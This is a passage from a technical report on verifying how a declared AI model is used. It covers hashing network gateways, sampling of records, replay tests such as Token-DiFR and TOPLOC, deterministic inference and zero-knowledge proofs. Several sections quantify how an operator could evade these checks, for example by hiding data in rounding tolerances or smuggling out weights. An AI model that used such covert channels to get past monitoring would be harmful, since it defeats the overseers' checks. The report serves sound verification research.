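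If an operator also encrypts its internal links, the gateway hashes the encrypted data, and the operator stores the keys with its records so that the trusted cluster can decrypt the records after the sessions end. It is unclear how often this would be necessary. Cankaya and colleagues expect traffic to reach the building encrypted, whereas Cankaya, writing a few months earlier, thought that providers usually remove the customer's encryption at an outer site and that the traffic is often readable when it arrives. Storing the keys works in either case, unless they exist only inside trusted execution environments, because then even the operator cannot hand them over.

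### What the gateway hashes

A network splits each message into packets. Each packet has a payload, which is a piece of the message, and a header, which holds addresses and other numbers used to deliver it. The gateway hashes only the payloads. It rewrites parts of the headers, and operators do not normally keep headers, so they could not later reproduce a hash that included them.

Each hash covers a fixed number of packets. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets to a hash and one token (a word or part of a word) in each packet. M writes two replies, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. The operator keeps an index of which replies each hash covers. When the verifier draws the first hash, the operator submits both replies, and the trusted cluster has to rebuild exactly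 the same 150 packets to get the same hash.

The group size is a compromise between how many hashes the verifier must store and how much traffic each check involves. If every packet had its own hash, opening a hash would expose only a word, but the verifier would have to store an enormous number of them. A single hash for a whole month would make storage trivial, but the trusted cluster would have to rebuild that month's traffic to check anything.

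Very small groups also fail to protect the text, because their contents are easy to guess. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could identify a single hashed token by computing the hash of every token in the vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could make 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, this is enough to recover passages of nearly seven tokens, since 1,000⁷ is 10²¹. They suggest either sending at least ten tokens at a time, which would make replies appear in short bursts, or making each hash cover more packets, with 100 packets per hash being enough to prevent this kind of guessing.

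### Random numbers that neither side chooses

Some numbers in a header are supposed to be unpredictable. An outsider who could predict a connection's starting number might be able to take over the connection, so a fixed formula would be unsafe. But a number that looks random can also be a coded message. Neither the verifier nor the operator would therefore want the other to choose these numbers.

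The gateway therefore overwrites them with numbers that both sides produce together. Each side picks a number in secret and commits to it with a hash. After both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If the operator picked 0110 and the verifier 1011, the result would be 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number, and the result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. The two devices generate these numbers in bulk beforehand and use them up in order, so packets don't have to wait for the exchange.

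The gateway holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry information. The delay is 10 to 100 milliseconds, which someone reading a chat reply would hardly notice.

### How each side watches the other's device

The verifier has to trust the chip that computes the hashes, and that chip has to read customers' text. This is alarming for the operator, because the chip might also send the text to the verifier.

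Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters to deal with this. A splitter divides the light in a fibre into two beams that carry the same signal. It contains no processor, so it cannot be programmed. One splitter sits on the fibre from the hashing chip to the verifier and gives the operator a copy of everything that leaves the chip. The operator already has the text, so it can compute the same hashes and compare them with the copy. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents the operator from interfering with the beam going to the verifier.

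The verifier's hashing chip might still signal to the verifier through the timing of its hashes, so the hashes pass through a device, controlled by the operator, that sends them on at regular intervals. Because this device might alter the hashes, a second splitter placed after it returns a copy to the chip, which can confirm that they match the hashes it sent.

This arrangement doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip, which is a considerable advantage because it is very hard to show that a chip has no hidden functions. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique for inspecting a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Two rival states might find it easier to agree on what an optical splitter does than on what a chip does.

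### A design without a machine

Nobody has yet built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software and say the set-up still needs empirical validation. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. On their most pessimistic assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. The simulation was an ordinary Python program, whereas the real device would use dedicated circuits, so the gap is less worrying than it looks. They estimate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with an eighth of its capacity.

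The parts have also been used elsewhere. The German stock exchange uses dozens of taps to copy and timestamp trading data, and some traders do try to hide what they are doing. Cankaya also mentions a German network card officially approved for secret military networks. These precedents make it likely that the hardware can be fast and accurate enough, but they are weaker evidence about security, because a stock exchange controls the network it taps, while here the inspected party does.

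An unreliable gateway would also be expensive for the operator, because all of the operator's business passes through it. Cankaya estimates that a single 256-chip unit brings in about $100,000 of revenue a day.

The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of racks with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team is responsible for attacking the system. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo gives no detection rates for either project.

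The largest assumption in the gateway design is that data can leave the building only through a gateway. A hidden cable or radio link would carry data that no gateway had hashed. The whole scheme therefore depends on physically monitoring the site, but Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to work out how. The gateway is meant to make the results of secret work hard to take out, but it does not stop the operator from running that work inside, so a verifier would need other evidence about what the chips were doing.

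Even with a sealed building, some information could leave in M's own replies. Replay of a logged reply allows small deviations, which could hide a little information in each token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the total at up to 40 megabits a second for a fully busy cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to take out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and stricter replay would reduce it. If designers could close that route, Cankaya expects the remaining hidden capacity of a tapped link to be about 100 bits a second. At that rate the same model would take some 2,500 years, but the link could still carry about a megabyte a day, the text of a long novel. He regards the size of this capacity on real traffic as the most important open question about whether north-south taps are enough by themselves.

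### How many records the verifier has to open

The verifier cannot open everything, and the mathematics of sampling means that it does not have to. Suppose a share *p* of the records is false. A record drawn at random is then sound with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, the probability that all of *k* draws are sound is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

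1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

This is the formula that gave the chance of drawing a hidden customer's file. Cankaya and colleagues use it for records with *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 3,200:

0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.041

1 − 0.041 ≈ 0.96

If 0.1 per cent of records are misreported, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance when a share *p* is misreported, the verifier needs about 3/*p* random checks, so a share ten times smaller requires ten times as many.

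The formula does not include the total number of records, so sampling suits very large clusters. If the 10,000 chips in the example each produced 2,000 tokens a second for six months, they would write about 600 billion replies of 500 tokens. Opening 3,200 of them would expose about one reply in 200 million, so a patient whose notes passed through M would face little risk of having them read.

Sampling is good at showing that most of the record is accurate, but nearly useless for finding a handful of dangerous exchanges. If the operator misreported 0.1 per cent of replies, or 600 million, there would be a 4 per cent chance that the 3,200 draws missed them all. If it misreported only 10,000, the draws would have about one chance in 20,000 of hitting any.

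If the verifier recognised only half of the false records it drew, with each examination independent of the others, that would in effect halve *p*. Drawing 3,200 records would then give an 80 per cent chance of recognising at least one false record, and the verifier would have to draw 6,400 to restore the chance to 96 per cent.

Repeating random checks makes them more likely to catch an operator that keeps cheating. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a hashing tap, simulates a device that hides a training step in work it declares as inference. Its random checks have about a 46 per cent chance of catching the device in one reporting period, and above a 99.7 per cent chance over ten. The workloads are synthetic, so these figures illustrate how the chance of detection grows with repetition but are little evidence of how well a real tap would perform.

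Innocent failures are a harder problem. An honest operator that had lost 0.1 per cent of its records to faulty disks would fail about three of the 3,200 checks. An operator that had falsified 0.1 per cent would fail about as many, so the verifier could not tell them apart from the count alone. The two sides would have to agree in advance on a maximum rate of loss, well below the share of falsified records they want to detect. If an honest operator lost one record in 100,000, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of failing even one check.

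### What it costs to keep the contents

The operator has to store everything it might have to open. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes sent for each token, the amount is

200,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes a second

8 × 10¹⁰ × 86,400 ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁵ bytes a day

or about 7 petabytes a day. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and a large hard drive holds 28 terabytes, so the operator would fill about 250 drives every day.

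Cankaya and colleagues do the same calculation for 100,000 chips over a year and get 1,260 petabytes. At €500 a drive, storing this would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The cluster of 200,000 chips would need twice as much storage, about 2,520 petabytes, costing about €45 million a year. For the 10,000 chips in the example declaration, six months of traffic would fit on about 2,200 drives costing €1.1 million.

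These sums cover only the drives for a single copy, not the servers, electricity or building. One copy would probably not be enough. If 1 per cent of the drives failed before the inspection, the operator would be unable to open about 32 of 3,200 records and would appear to have cheated seriously. A second copy would double the cost of the drives, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

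In other respects, 7 petabytes is a generous upper bound. No cluster is fully busy around the clock, although 2,000 tokens a second is realistic for a busy chip, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reported about 14,800 a second for a server of eight. More importantly, nearly all of the 200 bytes are packaging that a chat service repeats with every token. Three bytes are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 200,000 by number. An operator that stored only those numbers and the rules for rebuilding the packaging would need about 0.1 petabytes a day. The rules would have to reproduce every byte, including times and serial numbers, because any difference would change the hash.

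The verifier has to store the hashes, which are 32 bytes each. With one hash per token, the hashes for 100,000 chips would take up 200 petabytes a year, more than ten times as much as the tokens themselves in compact form. Using one hash for every 150 packets reduces this to about 1.3 petabytes a year, so storage is unlikely to prevent a scheme of this kind from working.

### What developers keep today

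Developers already log requests for billing and to catch abuse, but they delete most of the contents long before a treaty inspector would want them. Ansari, who examined four large providers' documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026, reports that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. If M had the same terms, an inspector who arrived on 1 July could open records from June but none from January to May. Google's standard period was 90 days, with a separate 60-day arrangement for certain powerful models.

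OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from the monitoring logs or choose zero data retention. Hospitals are among the customers most likely to want such a contract. The operator may therefore lack records of the traffic it would most like to show the verifier. A hash by itself proves only that some data existed at a certain time.

Other logs belong to the customer. When Google records requests to other companies' models on its platform, it writes them to a database table that the customer owns. A verifier would need the customer's cooperation as well as the provider's to open those records.

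Confidential services would make opening records harder still, because they would run the model inside a trusted execution environment where even the provider could not read the requests. Ansari found that none of the four providers offered this through the interfaces customers use to access their models, although Google and Amazon rent out machines with some of the necessary protection. If such services become common, a gateway could still hash the encrypted traffic, but the operator could not decrypt it for the trusted cluster. The customer or the protected hardware would have to release the key.

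The mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy that are relevant to record-keeping and in use today rely on providers to keep their own records. All four providers count the tokens in each request and can trace requests to an account. Ansari rates both practices as deployable now, which means only that the technology is in commercial use. A regulator could therefore demand token counts almost immediately, but a provider could edit them as easily as any other log.

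Evidence that an outsider could check is further away. Ansari expects that signed reports stating that a reply came from protected hardware will need two or three years of integration work. He expects zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an operator prove that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model or the text, to take five to ten years. In a later note, Cankaya calls the second version of his draft system outdated because he now thinks such proofs could be useful sooner than he had assumed. He adds that there are promising ways to capture evidence that are less invasive than taps. Ansari's ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, gave the same rating for five and was more cautious on the other two. The taxonomy has no separate entry for hashing traffic at the edge of a data centre, which the gateway design depends on.

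Keeping logs longer would create a risk, because a store of every conversation with a model would tempt thieves and the operator's own government. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

As a compromise, the verifier could draw the sample daily, choosing about 18 records each evening from the hashes that had arrived since the day before, for a total of 3,200 over the six months. The operator would set those 18 aside for the trusted cluster and could delete the rest on its usual schedule. The chance of catching 0.1 per cent misreporting would stay the same. But if one of the 18 turned out to be false, the verifier could not check what the same customer had done months earlier.

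## Checking that the declared model produced the recorded outputs

A record that matches its hash may still have been false from the start. For example, M might be recorded as the source of the nurse's summary when another model produced it. The usual test is replay, in which a trusted cluster runs M on the recorded request and compares the result with the recorded reply.

### How replay works

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. Software then draws a token at random, which is why the same question can get different answers. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. The same model, input and seed should therefore give the same reply.

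Many serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, draw the token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The temperature sets how much the noise affects the choice of token. Suppose the temperature is 1 and M has just generated "The patient reports". The token "pain" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.2, "nausea" has 1.5 and 1.1, and "fever" has 0.3 and −0.4. The totals are 2.2, 2.6 and −0.1, so M outputs "nausea", which has the highest total. Anyone who has M, the text so far and the seed can compute the same totals.

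Checking a reply is faster than generating it. A server must generate tokens one at a time, but a verifier already has the whole reply and can get M's scores for every position in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. One disagreement also doesn't invalidate the later comparisons, because M scores each position using the recorded text before it, not the tokens M would have chosen.

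The trusted cluster needs M's weights, its settings and the code that samples the tokens. If the operator hands over a hash of the weights at the start of the period, it cannot bring a different model to the inspection.

### Why honest replays disagree

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

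A chip adds thousands of numbers to produce each score, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work and the software. The order also depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and they use different kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation) for batches of different sizes. The nurse's summary could therefore change because other people were using M at the same time.

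Usually the winning token is so far ahead that rounding makes no difference. When the two highest totals are almost equal, rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 per cent of the points they mapped, all the replies that had been identical up to that point continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8 per cent for a smaller model they ran on their own machine.

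A verifier that required the replay to match the recorded text exactly would therefore often accuse honest operators. Verifiers instead need to measure how far each recorded token is from the one the replay would have chosen.

### Telling noise from a substitution

Karvonen and colleagues subtract the recorded token's total from the highest total in the replay. If the tokens match, the result is zero. In the example, the score would be 2.6 − 2.2 = 0.4 if the log contained "pain", which rounding might explain, and 2.7 if it contained "fever", which is much harder to explain. The test, Token-DiFR, caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest.

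Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. Some set-ups had no deliberate fault but introduced noise by using different Nvidia chips, one chip or four, or another serving program. Each of the others had one deliberate fault: weights compressed from 16 bits per number to 4, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly worse; the model's working memory of the conversation compressed to 8 bits; the wrong seed; or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

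The table gives the area under the curve for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. This measures how well a test separates faulty batches of tokens from honest ones, with 0.5 no better than guessing and 1 perfect. The version used here counts only thresholds at which the test flags fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
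| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

*DiFR* reports a headline value above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights from 300 tokens, using a measure that includes high false-alarm rates. Under the stricter measure, which is more appropriate between rival states, the value at 300 tokens is 0.977, and perfect separation takes about 1,000 tokens, or two replies of 500.

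The failure to detect the temperature change is less serious than it looks, because M still generated the reply, with slightly more varied wording. The noise that hid the change came mostly from mixing types of chip. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

A more important gap is that none of the faults tested in *DiFR* was a different model or a retrained version of the same one. A different model should be easier to detect than compressed weights, because it would choose different words more often. Light retraining for a military customer might be harder to detect, since the retrained model could answer ordinary requests almost exactly as M would.

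Tests also differ in how well they resist deliberate evasion. The accuracy of a simpler test, which needs no seed and measures only how probable the recorded tokens were, fell almost to chance against an evader who had prepared for it. Token-DiFR remained accurate against the same evader.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested five companies that serve the open model Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Two gave results consistent with what they advertised. The other three diverged further, but at least two of them used an older conversation template with different standing instructions, which probably explained much of the difference. To make replay possible, a declaration would therefore have to specify the template, the number format and the serving software as well as the weights.

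These tests work best on faults that affect every reply. The 3,200 records in the earlier sampling example would contain about 1.6 million tokens of output, far more than Token-DiFR needs to show that the operator had used a compressed M for every reply. But if another model had produced only 0.1 per cent of the replies, the sample would contain about three of them, too few to change the average noticeably. The verifier would have to judge each reply separately, and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 32 false alarms. It would therefore need a second, stricter test for the flagged records, such as a replay on the same type of chip the operator used.

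### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Comparing words is a coarse test, because a compressed model often picks the same word as the original even though its internal numbers differ. In Karvonen and colleagues' second test, Activation-DiFR, the server saves a short summary of these numbers, which the verifier compares with its own. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test distinguished runs with 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly after two tokens and, under the strict measure, perfectly after four. It needs no shared seed, but the operator has to modify its serving software.

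*TOPLOC*, an earlier method of this kind, has had a large practical trial. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model using text generated by volunteers' computers around the world. Prime Intellect had no reason to trust these machines, so each one produced a TOPLOC proof for every piece of text, fingerprinting the model's final internal state every 32 tokens. Producing the proofs slowed generation by only about 1 per cent. A trusted machine could check them up to 100 times faster than the volunteers had generated the text. Volunteers didn't know which pieces it would check, so cheating on any of them put their rewards at risk.

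*TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the method detected every altered model, prompt and number format in its tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compression. But when they trained a separate threshold for each case, TOPLOC's fingerprints did detect compressed working memory, although the method needed more data than Activation-DiFR. The weakness therefore seems to be mainly in the threshold. Storage is manageable. At 258 bytes per 32 tokens, the example cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 2.5 petabytes of fingerprints in six months, enough to fill 90 large hard drives.

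A matching fingerprint shows that M reaches this internal state when given this text, but not that M generated the text. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added separate checks. One examined the probabilities M assigned to the recorded tokens, since text from a smaller model contains a cluster of tokens that M rates as improbable. Another checked that each reply had ended naturally or reached the maximum length.

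All these methods protect best against a company that wants to save money. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider running a cheaper model would still have to run the correct one to produce valid fingerprints, and so would save nothing. A state that wanted to hide a military use might be willing to pay to run both models.

### When a second model drafts the reply

Many providers speed up their services with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, keeps those it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects. This can make a service two to three times faster.

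Speculative decoding complicates Token-DiFR because a token may come from three different procedures, depending on whether the large model accepted the draft, replaced it or added another token. Karvonen and colleagues propose, but have not tested, having the server record which procedure produced each token and the verifier replay both models. The method of Rinberg and colleagues would need the same change. They add that some versions of speculative decoding accept any sufficiently probable draft. With those versions, more than one token would be acceptable at many positions, which would leave more room for hidden information.

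Speculative decoding should affect fingerprints less, because the large model still processes every token it accepts. TOPLOC's proofs could work much as before, although the different batch sizes might add noise. Jaghouar and colleagues' check on token probabilities should also work with the standard form of speculative decoding, which leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged, but it may not work with looser versions.

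### What the remaining tolerance allows

Any allowance for rounding gives a dishonest operator some choice over the text, and Rinberg and colleagues measured how much. They were concerned that someone who controlled a server could smuggle out the model's weights inside ordinary replies, but the same calculation applies to smuggling out the results of secret work on a declared cluster.

The test replays a logged reply and estimates how likely an honest run with the same seed would have been to produce each token. If *n* tokens are plausible at some position, the operator can hide log₂ *n* bits there, which is nothing for one token and one bit for two. The test raises its strongest alarm only when a token is both unlikely and outside the model's few highest-scoring choices. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test left less than 0.5 per cent of the output's information capacity unaccounted for, at a false-alarm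 rate of 1 in 10,000.

Because that rate is per token, an honest reply of 500 tokens would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one false alarm, and the 3,200 sampled records would contain about 160 false alarms. The verifier would therefore have to look for an unusual number of alarms and could not treat a single one as proof.

The 0.5 per cent sounds negligible, but large clusters write a great deal of text. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so a free choice among them carries about 17 bits. Cankaya and colleagues calculate what remains:

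0.005 × 17 ≈ 0.1 bits per token

0.1 × 2,000 tokens a second × 200,000 chips = 40,000,000 bits a second

This is the leak of 40 megabits a second mentioned earlier, which could carry out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Rinberg and colleagues give a figure of over 200 days for a model of the same size, almost entirely because they assume less traffic. They assume a terabyte of output a day, whereas 200,000 fully busy chips could produce about 74 terabytes a day. The 10,000 chips in the example declaration would leave 2 megabits a second unaccounted for, or about 4 terabytes over the six months.

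These worst cases assume that the operator controls every reply and uses every plausible alternative perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leakage to be much lower. About 2 per cent of tokens in their experiments were real branching points, and if each offered two choices, the limit would be 0.02 bits per token, or 8 megabits a second for the large cluster. But that lower limit holds only if the random numbers are strictly controlled, and an operator could choose prompts that produce more branching points. Even the worst-case figures hold only if the operator cannot choose the seeds. The two sides could generate the seeds jointly, as they would the gateway's random numbers.

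### Deterministic inference

If a server always added numbers in the same order, an honest replay would match the original to the last bit. The verifier could then ask the operator to explain any difference, and nobody could hide information in rounding differences. This approach, called deterministic inference, relies mainly on batch-invariant kernels, which process a request the same way regardless of how many others share the batch.

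According to *Vosti* (2026), these kernels took less than a year to go from a blog post to deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang, two of the main programs for serving models. Operators have been slow to use them because they reduce throughput. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 per cent fall in a server's throughput when a single request in the batch required determinism, and suggested that this was why people used determinism mostly for debugging and verification. In August, *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74 per cent. It proposed a faster approach that pads batches to standard shapes, since most fast kernels already give a request the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape.

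By November, the slowdown from making outputs exactly reproducible had fallen sharply in laboratory tests. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal service, while their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few settings that a server would otherwise adjust to the size of the batch. The main tests used four H100 chips and models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how well Detent would work across thousands of chips. If the result holds, exact replay would add 4 to 17 per cent to an operator's time per token, a slowdown that a government could plausibly require operators to accept.

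*Vosti* still found mismatches in both vLLM's and SGLang's modes when it varied how servers split long requests, whether they reused earlier computation, and whether they read a text in one pass or wrote it token by token. The difference between reading and writing matters most to a verifier, because a fast replay reads in one pass what the server wrote token by token. Xin and colleagues report exact agreement in this case too, provided both sides use the same kernels and settings.

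There is less evidence from full-scale services. Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model released in April 2026, as proof that deterministic kernels can work in production with little overhead. *Vosti*, however, describes the same kernels as part of DeepSeek's training system. Either way, most operators would have to change how they serve their models before a verifier could demand exact matches.

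An operator could instead record the make-up of every batch and let the trusted cluster recreate it. Cankaya and colleagues note that many fast serving programs already give identical results when the hardware, kernels and batch size are the same. The operator could then avoid the slower kernels, but the trusted cluster would need either the same type of chip or software that imitates that chip exactly. To check the nurse's request, the cluster might also have to load other customers' requests.

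### Proofs that need no replay

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights secret. The operator commits to the weights in advance, and the serving computer produces a mathematical certificate with the reply. Forging a certificate for a different computation is infeasible, and the verifier can check the certificate without running M. This would suit rival states well, because neither would have to trust a chip or put its best model in a shared facility.

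Until recently, proving cryptographically that a model produced a given output took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. They extrapolate this to 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. Two systems from November 2026 are far faster.

Anthropic released the first, FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve hides the weights and works on a Llama 4 model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a less demanding check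 that runs on the customer's own computer during the conversation, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. Processing requests in batches considerably reduces the time for each, but by default a FlashProve certificate covers only one token.

The second system, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens. It proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one chip. This took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and cost 6.4 cents. Because Sable's certificates are not zero-knowledge, each reveals a little about the computation. About 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

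Replay is still much cheaper, since checking a reply takes a fraction of the computing time needed to write it. How much this matters depends on how many replies the verifier wants to check. If M were the size of Qwen2.5-32B and each sampled record, including its request, were 4,096 tokens long, proving 3,200 records would cost about $205. Proving all 600 billion replies from the example would cost at least $4.7 billion, even if the operator paid to prove only the output. Proofs would cost more for a frontier model, but they look affordable for a small sample.

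A bigger obstacle than the price is that both systems prove a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, to avoid rounding problems. Solberg's whole-number version chose the same most likely token as the ordinary model at only 86.3 per cent of positions, although when he applied the method to two newer models, they scored almost as well on standard tests as the originals. For FlashProve the agreement was 91 to 93 per cent. An operator that had served the ordinary version of M could not prove its replies afterwards, so it would have to serve the whole-number version to every customer from the first day of the declaration.

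As a compromise, the server can prove only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the intermediate numbers and later reveals those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, the verifier checks much less of the computation and sees some of the weights.

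Two months before these systems appeared, Ansari estimated that zero-knowledge proofs were five to ten years away. That estimate now looks too long for proving small samples of outputs, though it may still be right for proving every output of a large service. Attestation by the chip would take far less computation but would require trust in the hardware.

### The same reply for a different customer

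Replay and proofs can show that M, with these weights and this seed, turned the recorded request into the recorded reply. They can't show who sent the request, because the customer's name is not part of the computation, or whether the claims in it are true. Suppose an army medic sends M the same patient notes as the nurse, through an application with the same standing instructions, and the server uses the same seed. M writes the same summary, and both records pass every test. If the medic adds a sentence claiming to work at a civilian hospital, M processes it like any other text, and the replay still matches.

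## Judging from the records what the model was used for

To test the declaration's claim that M serves civilian customers and no armed force, a person or program has to read the logged requests and judge why someone made them. Cankaya and colleagues exclude this judgement from their gateway design, and there is no reliable method for making it.

### One request, two purposes

A hospital would find it hard to explain a request to calculate a howitzer's range, but most requests are much less distinctive. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models. The tool found a group of conversations about traffic management and route planning, which might interest a bus company or an army that needed to move ammunition. An army's requests for help with payroll, emails and faulty software would also look like those of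 any large employer.

A rule about topics is therefore easier to check than a rule about users. Baker and colleagues suggest expressing military limits as limits on the use of certain data, such as weapons data, and a verifier could look for such content in a log. But the example declaration excludes armed forces altogether, so the operator would break it even if an officer used M only to correct spelling. For such a rule, the logged text is most useful alongside the customer file. An account registered to a hospital but used mainly for questions about drone maintenance deserves a closer look, even if neither the file nor the requests would be suspicious alone.

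### Writing use categories

The operator could start by sorting its traffic into categories such as clinical notes, teaching and software development, and list the permitted ones in the inference plan that Harack and colleagues propose. Writing categories that a program can apply is hard. In spring 2026, three outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR studied Claude's users through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the results were sensitive to the wording of the questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

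Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains one cause. When Claude is asked for a judgement about every conversation, it will make one even if nothing in the conversation supports it. In a hypothetical example, Claude decides that a user dislikes running because the user asked for book recommendations. A verifier that asked what military purpose each request might serve would probably get an answer even for a cake recipe, so every list of categories needs a "none of these" option.

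Some conversations also belong in several categories. Anthropic estimates that about 10 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. When Clio forms its own groups, two runs on the same data produce different groups. The operator and the verifier would have to fix the categories, the questions and the version of the classifier in advance, or they could disagree in good faith about the same log.

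Even then, the operator could file a military request under "transport", so its sorting is only another declaration. The verifier has to run its own classifier on at least a sample of the requests.

### Rare uses and false alarms

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that reads a request and its reply and decides whether they belong to a certain category. All four providers that Ansari examined already offer filters that use classifiers to block some outputs, mainly to stop users from misusing a model. Ansari combined three levels of attacker skill with four roles, from developer to user, and rated such filters inadequate in five of the twelve cases.

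Suppose that one request in a million is prohibited. With the sampling formula used for false records, the chance that 3,200 random draws include a prohibited request is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier needs about 3 million draws. The example cluster would write some 600 billion replies in six months, of which 600,000 would be answers to prohibited requests. A sample that could show the log to be almost entirely accurate would therefore probably miss all 600,000.

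Three million records are too many for people to read, so a classifier would have to read them first. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent requests, then in every million requests it flags

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

innocent ones for each prohibited one. Even if it never misses a violation, a flagged request has only about one chance in a thousand of being one. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is not especially pessimistic. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that an improved filter against misuse refused about 0.05 per cent of production traffic, which would still mean some 500 false alarms for each violation.

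For the sample of 3 million, the classifier would flag about 3,000 innocent requests and three prohibited ones. At five minutes each, one person could review them in about 250 hours, or six working weeks. That workload is manageable, but the reviewer would read thousands of innocent people's exchanges, many of them about poisons, infections or computer security, the subjects most likely to cause false alarms. Checking all 600 billion replies would produce about 600 million false alarms, far too many for people to review.

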